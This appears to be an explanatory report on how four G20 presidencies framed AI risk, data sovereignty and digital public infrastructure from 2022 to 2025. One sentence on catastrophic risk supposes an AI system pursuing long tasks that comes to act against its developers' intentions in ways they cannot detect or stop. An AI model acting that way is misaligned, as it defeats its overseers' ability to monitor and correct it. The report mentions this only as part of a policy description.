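# AI risk on the G20 agenda under Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, 2022–2025

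## How can the country that chairs the G20 influence what counts as an AI risk?

The country that chairs the Group of Twenty (G20) cannot order anyone to accept its view of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but it has considerable influence over which risks the members discuss and whose wording they use. The G20 is a forum in which the governments of the world's largest economies coordinate policy, and its members adopted common principles on AI in 2019. Four emerging economies chaired it in turn from 2022 to 2025: Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa. They mostly raised unequal access to AI, loss of control over data, bias and disinformation. In the same years, a separate series of diplomatic meetings addressed the danger of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models.

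### Members and rules

The G20's members are the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the South African Government's web page *G20 Presidency*, members account for 85% of world output and about two thirds of the world's population. The African Union, which joined in 2023, is the only member added since the G20 was founded.

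The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat, and its commitments are not binding. The fullest account of how it works is the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), an evaluation that the leaders requested in 2024. It drew on a survey answered by 20 of the 21 members. Eighty per cent of members called the present level of informality appropriate, and 35 per cent thought the G20 had not been effective in carrying out what it had agreed. Some members connect the two results, arguing that governments agree so often because their agreements do not bind them.

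A "G20 AI risk" is therefore a shared phrase rather than a legal category. Officials may use it at home or in other negotiations if they find it useful. In the same survey, 75% of members named the 2019 AI principles as a milestone of the G20's digital work, but only two remarked on the principles' influence on national policy. Members were also assessing their own group's work, so the 75% is better evidence that they value the principles than that the principles have had an effect.

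The G20's informality can also work against a member. The United States, which holds the chair in 2026, has shut out South Africa, which has no membership clause to invoke because the G20 has no charter. The African Union is now Africa's only representative in the group, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026).

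### From a priority to an agreed text

A G20 presidency lasts one year, from 1 December to 30 November. At Cannes in 2011, the G20 leaders decided that after 2015 the presidency would rotate among regional groups of countries. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda, runs the meetings and drafts the texts.

South Africa's presidency shows how a chair's priorities reach the working groups. Officials began with a general plan, the South African G20 Presidency's *G20 South Africa Presidency Concept Note and Calendar* (2025), under the theme "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability". They asked every working group to use its opening issue note, a short paper in which the chair sets out the group's topics for the year, to explain how its work related to the presidency's priorities. The most important group for AI is the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG), which started as a task force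 in 2016 and became a standing group in 2021. Brazil's 2024 note, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Issue Note*, lists discussion questions and expected outcomes under its priorities. South Africa's note, the South African G20 Presidency's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), has four priorities, the last of which is "Equitable, inclusive and just artificial intelligence", so the chair had described AI in these terms from the outset.

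Officials from all the members then negotiate a text. The 2025 group met four times, first by video in February and finally in Cape Town in late September. If the officials agree, their ministers adopt the text as a declaration. The leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, later negotiate the leaders' declaration, which heads of state and government adopt by consensus at the yearly summit. The sherpas may copy sentences from the ministers' declaration, mention it briefly or leave it out.

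Under Brazil's presidency in 2024, the G20's Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG) took up information integrity, which roughly means that people can get reliable, diverse and accurate information in good time. The policy research network Global Solutions Initiative describes it as a new priority for the group that year and points to Brazil's issue note. In September, the digital ministers included it in the declaration they adopted at Maceió (G20, 2024). Renata Mielli, who negotiated the AI text for Brazil, said in Rediff's *G20 Agrees to Fight Disinformation & AI Guidelines* that Brazil hoped the leaders' declaration would refer to it too.

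A harm named in an issue note reflects the chair's opinion. Once ministers adopt the wording, every member government has accepted it, at least on paper, and a later chair can quote it back to them.

Besides setting the agenda, the chair writes the first draft, so other delegations have to argue for removing a sentence rather than for adding one. It also picks the experts. Brazil brought in the International Telecommunication Union, the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) and UNESCO as "knowledge partners". South Africa added the think tank Research ICT Africa, whose staff recall in *Building camels, not horses* (2025) that they helped to shape the group's conversations on AI, among other subjects. A chair can also commission studies to put a subject on the record even where the members will not adopt it as their own. In the Maceió declaration, ministers "welcome"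 a paper on the resources that countries need for AI, which was written with UNESCO and annexed to their text. They say only that the Brazilian presidency presented a toolkit for assessing countries' readiness for AI, which was also produced with UNESCO's support.

A chair can also create a new forum. In a launch speech published by the South African Presidency, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised that South Africa would create no new working groups or permanent structures. It instead set up three temporary task forces, including one on AI and data governance with a plan for its own high-level statement. This gave the chair a second place to write about AI. In the 2025 survey, only 30% of members rated such task forces as effective.

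The G20's need for consensus limits the chair's influence. *What is the G20* (2025), by South Africa's Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), points out that states in the United Nations General Assembly vote and a majority can prevail. In the G20, a single objection is enough to stop a text, and this affects the wording. When the Maceió ministers called for AI technology to reach developing countries, they included the phrases "voluntary technology transfer" and "on mutually agreed terms". Those qualifiers presumably reassured the members whose companies own the technology. A chair can get a harm named fairly easily, but it is harder to get governments to agree to a remedy they would have to pay for.

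### When members do not agree

When G20 members fail to reach consensus, the chair can still publish a chair's statement in the name of the presidency alone. Roelf and Kihara (2025) described the chair's summary from the February 2025 meeting of finance ministers in Cape Town as a regular feature of meetings that end without formal consensus. South Africa's finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, was "not happy" to be issuing one. The problem is not limited to developing-country chairs. In September 2026 the United States had to settle for a chair's statement from the finance ministers after China refused four of its seventeen paragraphs, according to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto.

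The wording usually shows whether a G20 text is a joint declaration or a chair's statement. The Maceió declaration opens "We, the G20 Ministers" and goes on to "commit". In the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), a chair's statement from South Africa's year, "the meeting" notes, recognises and welcomes. A few lines later, however, the wording changes to "we will promote access to computing power in African countries". Only the chair is behind that "we", but a reader who missed the heading could easily take it for a promise by the whole G20.

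A chair's statement can also protect an agreed text. At Maceió, members disagreed over whether the G20 should discuss Ukraine and Gaza. The Brazilian G20 Presidency (2024) kept the dispute out of the digital declaration by recording both positions in a separate half-page statement and referring the issue to the sherpas.

The consensus rule loosened in November 2025, when South Africa secured its leaders' declaration by what it called "sufficient consensus", although the United States and Argentina declined to endorse it. *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means* (Gu, 2025) contrasts this with the usual practice, under which no member in attendance objects. The 2025 declaration is therefore weaker evidence of what all members accept than those of the previous three years.

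### The starting text: the 2019 AI Principles

The G20 AI Principles are the natural baseline for judging whether these presidencies changed the list of AI risks. Trade and digital ministers adopted them in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed them at Osaka later that month. The principles are non-binding and come from an OECD recommendation. In the annex to the ministers' statement (G20, 2019), members "support" five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They only "take note" of five recommendations on national policy and international cooperation.

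The ministers already named a fair number of dangers. Their paragraph on the challenges of AI covers upheaval in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need to build capacity. The principle on robustness adds safety and bias, under which AI systems should pose no "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. Discrimination and inequality appear under the first two principles. Outside coders read the text in much the same way. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, tags its entry *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* with eight risk factors, including bias, explainability and privacy, and two harms, discrimination and the violation of civil or human rights. A second editor had not yet checked the entry.

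The G20 had already mentioned digital divides and bias before Indonesia took the chair, so a later mention of them is not new. The 2019 passages on AI do not mention disinformation, the concentration of AI in a few companies, a state's claim to control its own data, mass casualties or loss of human control, although the phrase "unreasonable safety risk" could be stretched to cover the last two.

### Two accounts of what can go wrong

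Risk framing is the choice of which harms to call risks, who is described as bearing them and who is asked to act. Each text can be checked on these three points. In the 2019 text, the harms are those just listed, and those described as bearing them are workers, vulnerable groups, "underrepresented populations" and developing countries. "AI actors", meaning those who build, deploy or run the systems, have the duty to act, while governments "should consider" a range of supporting policies.

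South Africa's concept note gives the clearest statement of the development-centred account of AI risk. It includes familiar harms from the use of AI, such as breaches of privacy, biased algorithms, disinformation and hate speech, but it attributes much of the danger to being excluded from AI or included on bad terms. The South African G20 Presidency cites an estimate of 2.9 billion people without internet access, and warns that where the global South does have access, it risks becoming "a site of data extraction" that supplies cheap digital labour and imports the finished products. The note also treats unequal infrastructure, concentrated markets and a shortage of skilled people as barriers in their own right. These harms fall on developing countries, and within them on women, poorer people and speakers of languages that are poorly represented in training data. The note asks governments,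 international organisations and companies to provide computing power, training, money and fairer rules on data, mostly as voluntary contributions.

The catastrophic-risk account concerns very large-scale harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples of such harm are mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control. A model good enough to speed up legitimate work in biology or computer security may also help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and a system that pursues long tasks on its own may come to act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot detect or stop. Everyone bears this risk, including people in countries with no AI industry who have never used the technology, but only the few companies that train such models and the governments with authority over them can act on it directly. The usual proposals are to test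 models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them against theft, and agree on conditions for halting development. Governments gave this account diplomatic standing outside the G20, at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023.

### Four presidencies in a row

The rules carry over little from one G20 chair to the next. The main means of continuity is the troika, in which the past, present and next chairs cooperate, and which leaders formalised at Cannes in 2011. Fewer than half the members surveyed in 2025 thought it effective in following up on earlier commitments, and many resist strengthening it because each presidency wants to set its own agenda. The troika's membership can still matter. It consisted of Indonesia, India and Brazil in 2023 and of India, Brazil and South Africa in 2024, so countries from this group of four held all three seats in both years. The agreed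 texts also reflect the handover. In the text they agreed at Maceió, before South Africa's term began, ministers welcomed its plans to continue working on AI.

South African leaders described the four presidencies as continuous work. In a September 2024 speech published by the South African Presidency, Ramaphosa promised to build on the "efforts and successes" of the three earlier chairs. The foreign minister, Lamola (2025), spoke of "a longer lineage of presidencies of the global South" in *Special Session on G20 to the Virtual Global Town Hall 2025*. When the Johannesburg summit closed, Ramaphosa (2025) again presented the year's work as building on the developmental agenda of Indonesia, India and Brazil, in *Closing remarks at the G20 Leaders' Summit*. South Africa's government had reasons to claim this continuity, but outsiders group the years in the same way. Policy Innovation Lab's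 *The Evolution of the G20 Digital Agenda* (2026) analyses the four digital agendas together. The Global Policy Forum, which calls the results a "mixed bag at best" in *Solidarity, equality and sustainability?*, also counts four consecutive presidencies of the global South. The run ends with South Africa, which is followed by the United States, then the United Kingdom in 2027 and South Korea in 2028, according to the G20 Research Group.

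The G20's work on AI has been less continuous than the speeches suggest. In their concept note, South African officials listed Japan's 2019 principles, India's 2023 summit and Brazil's 2024 annex as the G20's earlier work on AI. They did not list Indonesia, whose place in the sequence depends on what it did about data.

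## How did control over data become a G20 dispute, and what did Indonesia do with it in 2022?

Control over data became a G20 dispute in 2019, when Japan held the presidency and promoted the free movement of data across borders. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to join the trade talks Japan launched to turn the idea into rules. When Indonesia held the presidency in 2022, it kept Japan's idea on the agenda and proposed principles for applying it, but the other members did not adopt them. AI hardly came up that year, and the Bali leaders' declaration does not mention it.

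### The quarrel at Osaka

Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, presented "data free flow with trust" at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019. Under it, companies could move data between countries as long as people, businesses and governments had good reason to trust the safeguards for privacy, security and intellectual property. An early argument for it, from the software industry's association BSA (2019), was that a common framework for data flows would improve the development of technologies such as AI.

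The Osaka summit of June 2019 produced two documents on the subject, with different signatories. Every G20 member accepted the leaders' declaration. In it, the leaders credited cross-border data flows with higher productivity and more innovation, listed privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security as challenges, and agreed that work on these could "further facilitate data free flow". Three members did not sign the other document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019), which has 24 signatories, seven of them from outside the G20. Its signatories launched the "Osaka Track", a process for negotiating trade rules on electronic commerce, and linked it to talks that 78 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had announced that January.

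The members who stayed out were India, Indonesia and South Africa, three of the four countries that would chair the G20 from 2022 to 2025. The fourth, Brazil, signed.

The *Osaka Declaration* contains no rule about data, so the objection was to where the talks might lead. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, reported that Japan, the United States, the European Union and others wanted sweeping rules on data flows, including a ban on data localisation laws, which require companies to keep data inside a country. Kanth wrote for a news service circulated by the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, and relied on participants and envoys who asked not to be named. The report is good evidence of how the three governments saw the matter, but not of what Japan intended.

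The three governments objected partly to the forum. The WTO decides by consensus among all its members and has had a work programme on electronic commerce since 1998. The Osaka Track also referred to talks at the WTO, but in those a self-selected group would write the rules, and countries outside it would lose the veto that consensus gives them. The three governments also wanted "policy space", the freedom to favour and regulate their own digital industries while these were still growing. A ban on data localisation would have removed one way of doing that.

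India also made an argument about who should profit from data. At the trade ministers' meeting in Tsukuba, its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said countries had a "sovereign right" to use personal, community and public data for their own people's welfare, according to The Hans India's *Countries must have sovereign right to use data for welfare of people*. In Osaka the foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, called data a "new form of wealth", as reported in Business Today's *Data new form of wealth, needs to take developing countries into account* (2019). Gokhale said the other BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) shared India's view that data should be dealt with at the WTO, but Brazil, Russia and China still signed the *Osaka Declaration*.

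President Donald Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed data localisation. India already required it for payment data. In April 2018 its central bank had given payment companies six months to store all their payment data only in India, so that the bank could monitor them effectively. American companies complained about the cost.

The countries that stayed out of the Osaka Track got a sentence into the leaders' declaration saying it is "necessary that legal frameworks, both domestic and international, should be respected". Kanth describes that sentence as a response to China, India and South Africa. Palit (2019), writing for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, thought India had still made a mistake by giving up the chance to shape digital trade rules to its benefit. That criticism is fair for the WTO talks but less so for the G20, where most later texts have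 paired Japan's phrase with some version of the "legal frameworks" sentence.

India's resistance lasted into 2020. That July, the G20 (2020) digital ministers added that freer data flows were "without prejudice to legitimate public policy objectives". Two months later, Goyal told trade ministers that India could not accept the concept, according to Business Standard's *India Not In A Position To Accept The Concept Of Data Free*. He called it "neither well understood" nor comprehensive enough in many countries' laws, and said developing countries needed room to finish writing their data laws, as Inc42's *Can’t Allow Free Flow Of Data Across Countries* reports.

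### Indonesia's attempt to define trust

Despite this history, Indonesia kept the phrase when it took the chair. It made data free flow with trust, together with cross-border data flows, one of the Digital Economy Working Group's three priorities, which did not include AI. The Jakarta Post's *People centered digital connectivity among issues raised at G20 digital economy meeting* (2022) lists the other two as connectivity and recovery from the COVID-19 pandemic, and digital skills and literacy.

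As chair, Indonesia could move the discussion from whether data should flow to what "trust" requires. At the group's third meeting, members sought a clear definition of trust and general principles on data flows, according to the news agency Antara. Indonesia proposed lawfulness, fairness and transparency. These were conventional principles, listed first in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. For a data transfer, they would presumably mean that the sender needs a legal basis, that the transfer does not deceive or unfairly harm the people concerned, and that those people can find out about it.

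Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, a director general at Indonesia's communications ministry, said everyone agreed that cross-border data flows needed regulation, but that G20 members still had to settle how to manage them, according to Antara's *Data flow management crucial for digital economy*.

### What the ministers issued in Bali

The digital ministers met in Bali on 1 September 2022 and adopted no declaration. Three weeks later Indonesia published the G20's *Minister's Letter and Chair's Summary* (2022), in which the chair, communications minister Johnny Plate, explained that members had not reached consensus. The obstacle was the war in Ukraine. Several members condemned Russia's invasion and its effects on the digital economy, while others replied that the working group had no mandate to discuss geopolitics. The summary also records an objection to disrupting "economic relations" that depend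 on digital infrastructure, probably a complaint about sanctions on Russia.

Plate maintained that ministers had "broadly reached a consensus on all the substantive issues". But according to Japan's Digital Agency, in *Minister Kono Participated in the G20 Digital Economy Ministers’ Meeting in 2022* (2022), there was no declaration because officials had failed to agree in the working group beforehand.

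The Bali text is a chair's summary, but it opens "We, the G20 Digital Economy Ministers" and reports agreement on all three priorities. The safest reading is that members had no recorded objection to the paragraphs on data but never formally adopted them.

The ministers affirmed the importance of data free flow with trust, subject to national and international law and to "legitimate public policy objectives". As practical steps, they mostly agreed to look for common elements in existing regulations, such as model contractual clauses, the standard terms that companies sending data abroad use to require the recipient to protect it.

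The ministers gave Indonesia's principles half a sentence. They "note the discussion" that Indonesia had started, and put the word "principles" in quotation marks. The same sentence mentions a "practical approach" and principles that regional and multilateral bodies had already established, which suggests that some members saw no need for a new set. At home, Plate presented this as recognition of Indonesia's efforts, according to Antara's *G20 DEMM yields consensus on three DEWG issues*. After the leaders' summit, Transform Health, a coalition that campaigns on digital health, concluded that members had not agreed how to achieve free flow with trust and had left the matter to India.

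### What the leaders agreed, and how little they had to do with AI

The leaders agreed on a joint declaration in November. President Joko Widodo said that they had argued about the Ukraine paragraph until midnight and that Russia's representative had accepted the result (Indonesia Business Post, 2022). The *Joint Statement—G-20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (G20, 2022) settled the dispute by recording both positions, stating that "most members" condemned the war and that there were "other views and different assessments". The digital ministers had tried something similar in September but could only issue a chair's summary.

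The first of the declaration's three paragraphs on digital policy deals with data. In it, the leaders "remain committed to further enable data free flow with trust" and to promote cross-border data flows. They also reaffirm the role of data in development and acknowledge the need to counter disinformation campaigns, cyber threats and online abuse.

AI does not appear in the leaders' declaration, though one of its 52 paragraphs covers how automation and digital technologies are changing work. In the digital ministers' summary, AI occurs only in lists of technologies that workers and small firms should learn to use. Neither the leaders nor the digital ministers reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles of 2019. This is partly because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the last day of Indonesia's term. But the G20 had been discussing AI for three years by then, and Indonesia could have continued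 that work.

Indonesia therefore added nothing directly to the G20's account of AI risk. But Indonesia, which had refused the Osaka Track, kept the argument about data inside the G20, so the next three chairs could continue it.

### "Data free flow with trust" after Bali

Members kept the phrase after 2022 but used it for different subjects. Under India's presidency in 2023, G20 digital ministers tied it to digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments. The leaders did the same in their New Delhi declaration (G20, 2023; sentence on data in Daily Excelsior, *G20 New Delhi Declaration*). At Maceió in 2024, members used it for data sharing among public bodies and with companies.

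South Africa's 2025 digital ministers' meeting ended with the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025), which uses the phrase "data free flow with trust" twice. One passage concerns digital public infrastructure, and the other treats free flow as a way to get safe, high-quality data sets for developing AI. Japan's Digital Agency pointed to this as support for its formula. The Johannesburg leaders' declaration, G20 (2025), has a section on AI and data governance that does not use the phrase.

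| Text | What it commits members to | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders, Osaka, 2019 | They "can further facilitate data free flow" by addressing privacy, security and similar challenges | Respect for domestic and international legal frameworks |
| G20 digital ministers, Bali, 2022 (chair's summary) | They "affirm the importance of enabling" it | International and domestic legal frameworks; "legitimate public policy objectives" |
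| G20 leaders, Bali, 2022 | They "remain committed to further enable" it | None in the same sentence; the role of data for development follows |
| G20 leaders, New Delhi, 2023 | They "recognise the importance" of it | "Applicable legal frameworks"; the role of data for development |
| G20 digital ministers, Maceió, 2024 | They "reaffirm the importance of enabling" it | Domestic and international legal frameworks; the role of data for development |
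| G20 digital meeting, Cape Town, 2025 (chair's statement) | It "reiterated the importance" of it for AI | Domestic, regional and international legal frameworks; the role of data for development |

The Bali leaders made the firmest promise, with the fewest conditions. From 2023 members mostly called the free flow of data "important" and routinely added respect for legal frameworks as a condition. That condition lets a government whose own law requires local storage endorse the wording without changing that law. Japan had itself moved some way towards this position, since its digital minister, Taro Kono, called in Bali for regulations to work together while respecting each country's approach to data governance.

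The G20 Research Group's *2022 G20 Bali Summit Final Compliance Report* (2023) gave thirteen members full marks and seven partial marks for keeping the Bali promise, an average of +0.65 on a scale from −1 to +1. India and Japan received full marks, while Britain, France and Canada got only partial ones. India and Japan had taken very different stands on data flows, so their full marks are further evidence that the promise probably did not oblige either of them to do much.

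### What data sovereignty can mean

Data sovereignty is the claim that a state may decide how data about its people and economy are stored, moved and used. Governments use the term for at least three aims: keeping data in the country (localisation), having the power to regulate their use, and owning the value others make from them. A law can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

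Health records show the difference. Suppose a foreign company wants to train a diagnostic model on the patient records of a country's public hospitals.

Data localisation rules require records to stay on servers inside the country. They are meant to guard against losing physical control of the records, whether because a foreign court or intelligence service obtains them or because a foreign supplier cuts off access. A foreign company can comply by renting a local data centre, training its model there and taking the finished model home. No records formally cross the border, although a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The country may still have to buy the product at full price.

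Under regulatory authority, the records may leave the country but remain subject to its rules. The company might need a legal basis or patients' consent, submit to audits, and delete data on request. The danger is misuse beyond the reach of the law, such as re-identifying patients or selling the records to insurers. Enforcement is difficult because a regulator has little power over a company with no staff or assets in the country, and because removing one patient's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. A company could also comply with every privacy rule without paying the country anything.

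In 2019, Goyal and Gokhale were asserting ownership of value. This claim addresses extraction, in which a country supplies the data and foreigners keep the profit. The remedy might be a fee, a share of revenue, cheap access to the model or training for local researchers. *Opportunities in Data Governance* (Kobayashi and Sanchez-Cacicedo, 2023), a policy brief written for India's presidency, described a related divide between those who capture the rents of the digital economy and those who only use it. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, asked South Africa's AI task force for rules that reflect "fair remuneration for data contributions".

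This claim does not specify who owns the data. Goyal spoke of personal, community and public data together, but a payment to the finance ministry does not reach the patients. A government could also sell records that patients never agreed to share. "National ownership" can therefore conflict with a community's claim to its data.

India's payments rule shows how the meanings overlap. It is a localisation rule, but the central bank justified it by the need for supervision, which falls under regulatory authority. Localisation plausibly helps with supervising payments, because a supervisor may need the records quickly and cannot count on a foreign company or court to hand them over. The argument is weaker in the hospital example, because the hospitals hold the originals anyway.

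### Objections to data sovereignty

Companies object mainly to the cost of localisation rules, which can force them to duplicate data centres in every country. Small countries suffer most, since their markets may not justify the expense. They may also have too few patients to train a good model on their own records, so pooling records across borders could serve them better. The World Economic Forum's *Paths Towards Free and Trusted Data Flows* (2020) argued more generally that restrictions reduce the economic and social benefits of data. These arguments are strong against localisation but weak against a rule that lets records travel on condition of consent, audit or payment, although such conditions have drawbacks of their own.

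The charge of protectionism is harder to answer, because it is partly true. The World Economic Forum lists industrial policy among the motives for restricting data, alongside privacy, security and access, and the countries that asked for policy space in 2019 openly wanted to build up their own digital industries. Their defenders can reply that free flow also favours some companies, those that already have the computing power to exploit the data. The disagreement then depends on whether protection would produce capable domestic firms or only shelter weak ones, and neither side in the Osaka dispute offered much evidence about this. For the health records, a shared licence to the model would be a more direct way to gain from the data than a rule about where servers are located.

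The most serious objection is state surveillance, because the government that claims to protect the data is itself the threat. A state that holds all health records at home, under its own law, can search them for people with HIV or women who have had abortions. One reply is that foreign storage offers little protection, since the government can usually order the hospital to hand over its copy. Another is that properly designed regulation includes an independent data protection authority and courts that can refuse the government too.

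But the G20 wording does not require either. "Applicable legal frameworks" covers a law that lets the police read everything as well as a strict privacy law. The Bali ministers included a limit on arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy in their paragraph on digital identity, but not in their paragraphs on data flows.

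## What did India's presidency change in 2023?

India's presidency brought AI back into the leaders' declaration after its absence at Bali and won agreement on "digital public infrastructure", meaning shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange. The AI passage is short and commits governments to little beyond further talks. The infrastructure agreement was more original because ministers treated exclusion from digital services as a failure of design and funding that governments could fix, but they hardly connected the infrastructure with AI.

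### The AI passage, phrase by phrase

The G20 leaders met in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September 2023. Their passage on AI, headed "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Responsibly for Good and for All", is one paragraph followed by three commitments. In the paragraph, they first mention the "prosperity" that AI promises, then call it their "endeavour" to use AI for the public good while protecting people's rights and safety. The word "endeavour" commits them only to trying to do this.

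The passage then lists eleven issues that "must be addressed": safety, privacy, data protection, bias, fairness, ethics, human rights, accountability, regulation, human oversight, and transparency and explainability. "Must" is the strongest verb in the passage, but the sentence does not name who must address these issues. In 2019 members had at least placed the duty on "AI actors". The list also mixes harms such as bias, values such as fairness, and government responses to harms, such as regulation. Governments that want more regulation and those that want less can both accept that regulation "must be addressed".

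Most of the 2023 list comes from the G20's 2019 AI principles. "Regulation" is new, and "appropriate human oversight" is partly new, since the 2019 text already included "capacity for human determination". The list leaves out labour-market upheaval, which ministers had named as a challenge of AI in 2019.

The leaders then promise to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI" in order to unlock AI's potential, "equitably share its benefits" and "mitigate risks". In the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, Raina and Batra (2024) took "mitigate" to mean reducing the severity or probability of losses. They took "promote" to include supporting existing efforts, so governments did not have to start new ones. Even a verbal affirmation could count as action. By these criteria, all twenty members kept the promise in full.

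Even so, the promise of talks about governing AI internationally was new. Raina and Batra's history of earlier leaders' texts lists commitments on a human-centred approach to AI (2019), discussions among governments, companies and other interested groups (2020), and help for small firms (2021), but none to hold such talks.

The three commitments below the paragraph are narrower. Leaders reaffirm the 2019 principles and will "endeavour to share information" on ways of using AI in the digital economy. This wording fits successful applications better than accidents or dangerous capabilities. Leaders will also promote responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030.

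The other commitment concerns rules for AI. Leaders promise a "pro-innovation" approach, which they label "regulatory/governance", and want it to get the most good out of AI while it "takes into account the risks". The European Union was preparing a binding AI law, while India's government had told its parliament in April that it was not considering one. Both could agree to this wording because "regulatory" covers a statute and "governance" covers voluntary guidance. The wording on risks is weaker than the wording on benefits, since a regulator can take a risk into account and then accept it.

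### Digital public infrastructure and the harm of being left out

The Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, described digital public infrastructure as platforms for identification, payments and data exchange that help countries deliver essential services. Its examples were Aadhaar, India's identity system, and UPI, India's payment platform.

Suppose a government wants to pay a grant to farmers after a drought. The identity system confirms that each claimant is a real person who has not already claimed. The payment system sends the money to that person's account. If the farmer later applies for a loan, the data exchange lets a bank see the payment record with the farmer's consent. These systems are infrastructure because other services can reuse them. A health service, for example, can use the same identity system instead of building its own.

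In Bengaluru on 19 August, the digital ministers agreed on a description of such systems. The G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) describes them as shared, secure and able to work with one another, and as a means of providing "equitable access" to public and private services "at societal scale". Members agreed unanimously to everything except the section on the war in Ukraine, which was issued as a chair's summary. The ministers also welcomed a voluntary framework with three components (technology, governance and community) and twelve suggested principles. Under the first, inclusivity, builders should reduce economic, technical and social barriers and "avoid erroneous algorithmic bias". Others deal with privacy, human rights, intellectual property and ways for users to complain.

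The G20 had talked about digital divides for years, mostly as gaps in connections and skills. The Bengaluru ministers kept that language but also treated exclusion as a failure of the system itself. On this view, a payment system meant to reach everyone has failed if it leaves out the poorest villages, and somebody can be asked to fix it. The ministers also warned that a lack of safeguards, steady financing and technical help can result in badly built systems, which lead to data breaches and "improper and unlimited access to personal data". The people at risk are mainly the underserved in low- and middle-income countries. The ministers asked governments, donors and companies to help through voluntary financing.

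The framework is weaker on exclusion caused by the systems themselves. If a clinic or ration shop requires a digital identity, someone whose fingerprints will not scan is worse off than under a paper system. The principles on inclusivity and complaints cover this case in general terms, but none of the twelve includes a recommendation that governments keep an offline alternative.

India had to work for the agreement on digital public infrastructure. In *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure*, Chaudhuri (2023) recalls that few people expected a consensus after the working group's first meeting in February. In April, officials and experts thought the group might manage a loosely worded paragraph at best. By June, nineteen of the twenty negotiating teams were close to agreement. India had meanwhile been negotiating similar language into joint statements with the United States,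 the European Union and France, so officials in those governments encountered the idea both there and in the G20. Chaudhuri, who then directed the think tank Carnegie India, clearly admires the result but is specific about what India gave up for it. Negotiators added disclaimers that the infrastructure is an "evolving concept" which countries may adapt, and they made room for proprietary software, although enthusiasts would have preferred open-source systems.

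The leaders welcomed India's follow-up plan to build and maintain an online repository of digital public infrastructure. They only took note of its second proposal, the One Future Alliance, which was meant to provide training, technical assistance and funding to poorer countries.

The working group's three priorities were digital public infrastructure, security and skills, and did not include AI. The ministers listed AI among the topics Brazil planned to take up, and an annex on training mentions jobs that automation and AI may eliminate. The sherpas therefore had no ministerial paragraph on AI to copy, and presumably drafted most of the leaders' passage themselves.

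### What leaders said after the text was settled

The leaders issued their declaration on Saturday, 9 September, and debated AI on Sunday in a session called "One Future". The speeches came too late to change the text, so they are better read as a record of what governments wanted beyond it.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made the most specific proposal, calling for a new global framework for AI risks and a body similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). The IPCC assesses published research for governments but does not tell them which policies to adopt. An equivalent for AI would let governments that disagree about the dangers start from the same evidence. Scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators would provide knowledge about both the benefits and the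 risks.

The proposal has two difficulties. The IPCC takes years to complete each round of major reports, and AI changes much faster. Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI, so an AI panel would depend on the firms whose products it was assessing. Von der Leyen seemed encouraged by the industry's attitude, remarking that the "makers and inventors of AI" were themselves asking politicians for regulation. Their request is a reason to act, but companies that ask for rules may also hope to shape them.

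In New Delhi, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "systemic societal risks". Within days, in her State of the Union speech, she repeated the idea of an AI panel and added the warning by AI developers and academics about "the risk of extinction from AI", as the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported. Her reasons for leaving the warning out of her G20 statement are unclear, but the omission shows that a politician who took extinction seriously enough to cite it at home could discuss AI at the G20 without mentioning it.

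Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the same session that members needed to go "one step further" than the 2019 principles. He proposed a framework for "Responsible Human-Centric AI governance", to which India would contribute suggestions (PMIndia, *PM's Statement at G20 Summit Session 3*). Outside the session, Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, spoke about addressing the ethics of AI in common rules. He said the process was just starting, partly among experts, and would deepen the following year (Bloomberg, *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight*, 2023). South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, named the digital divide, cybercrime and fake news as threats to freedom and recalled an earlier proposal for an international organisation to set digital norms (*Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the G20 Summit Session III*).

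| Proposal or concern | Who raised it | What the leaders' AI passage contains |
|---|---|---|
| A panel like the IPCC | von der Leyen | Nothing |
| A global framework for AI risks, or for AI governance | von der Leyen; Modi | A promise of "further discussions on international governance" |
| Common rules on ethics | Lindner | "Ethics" as one item in the list, with no common rules |
| An international organisation for digital norms | Yoon | Nothing |
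| Fake news | Yoon | Nothing |
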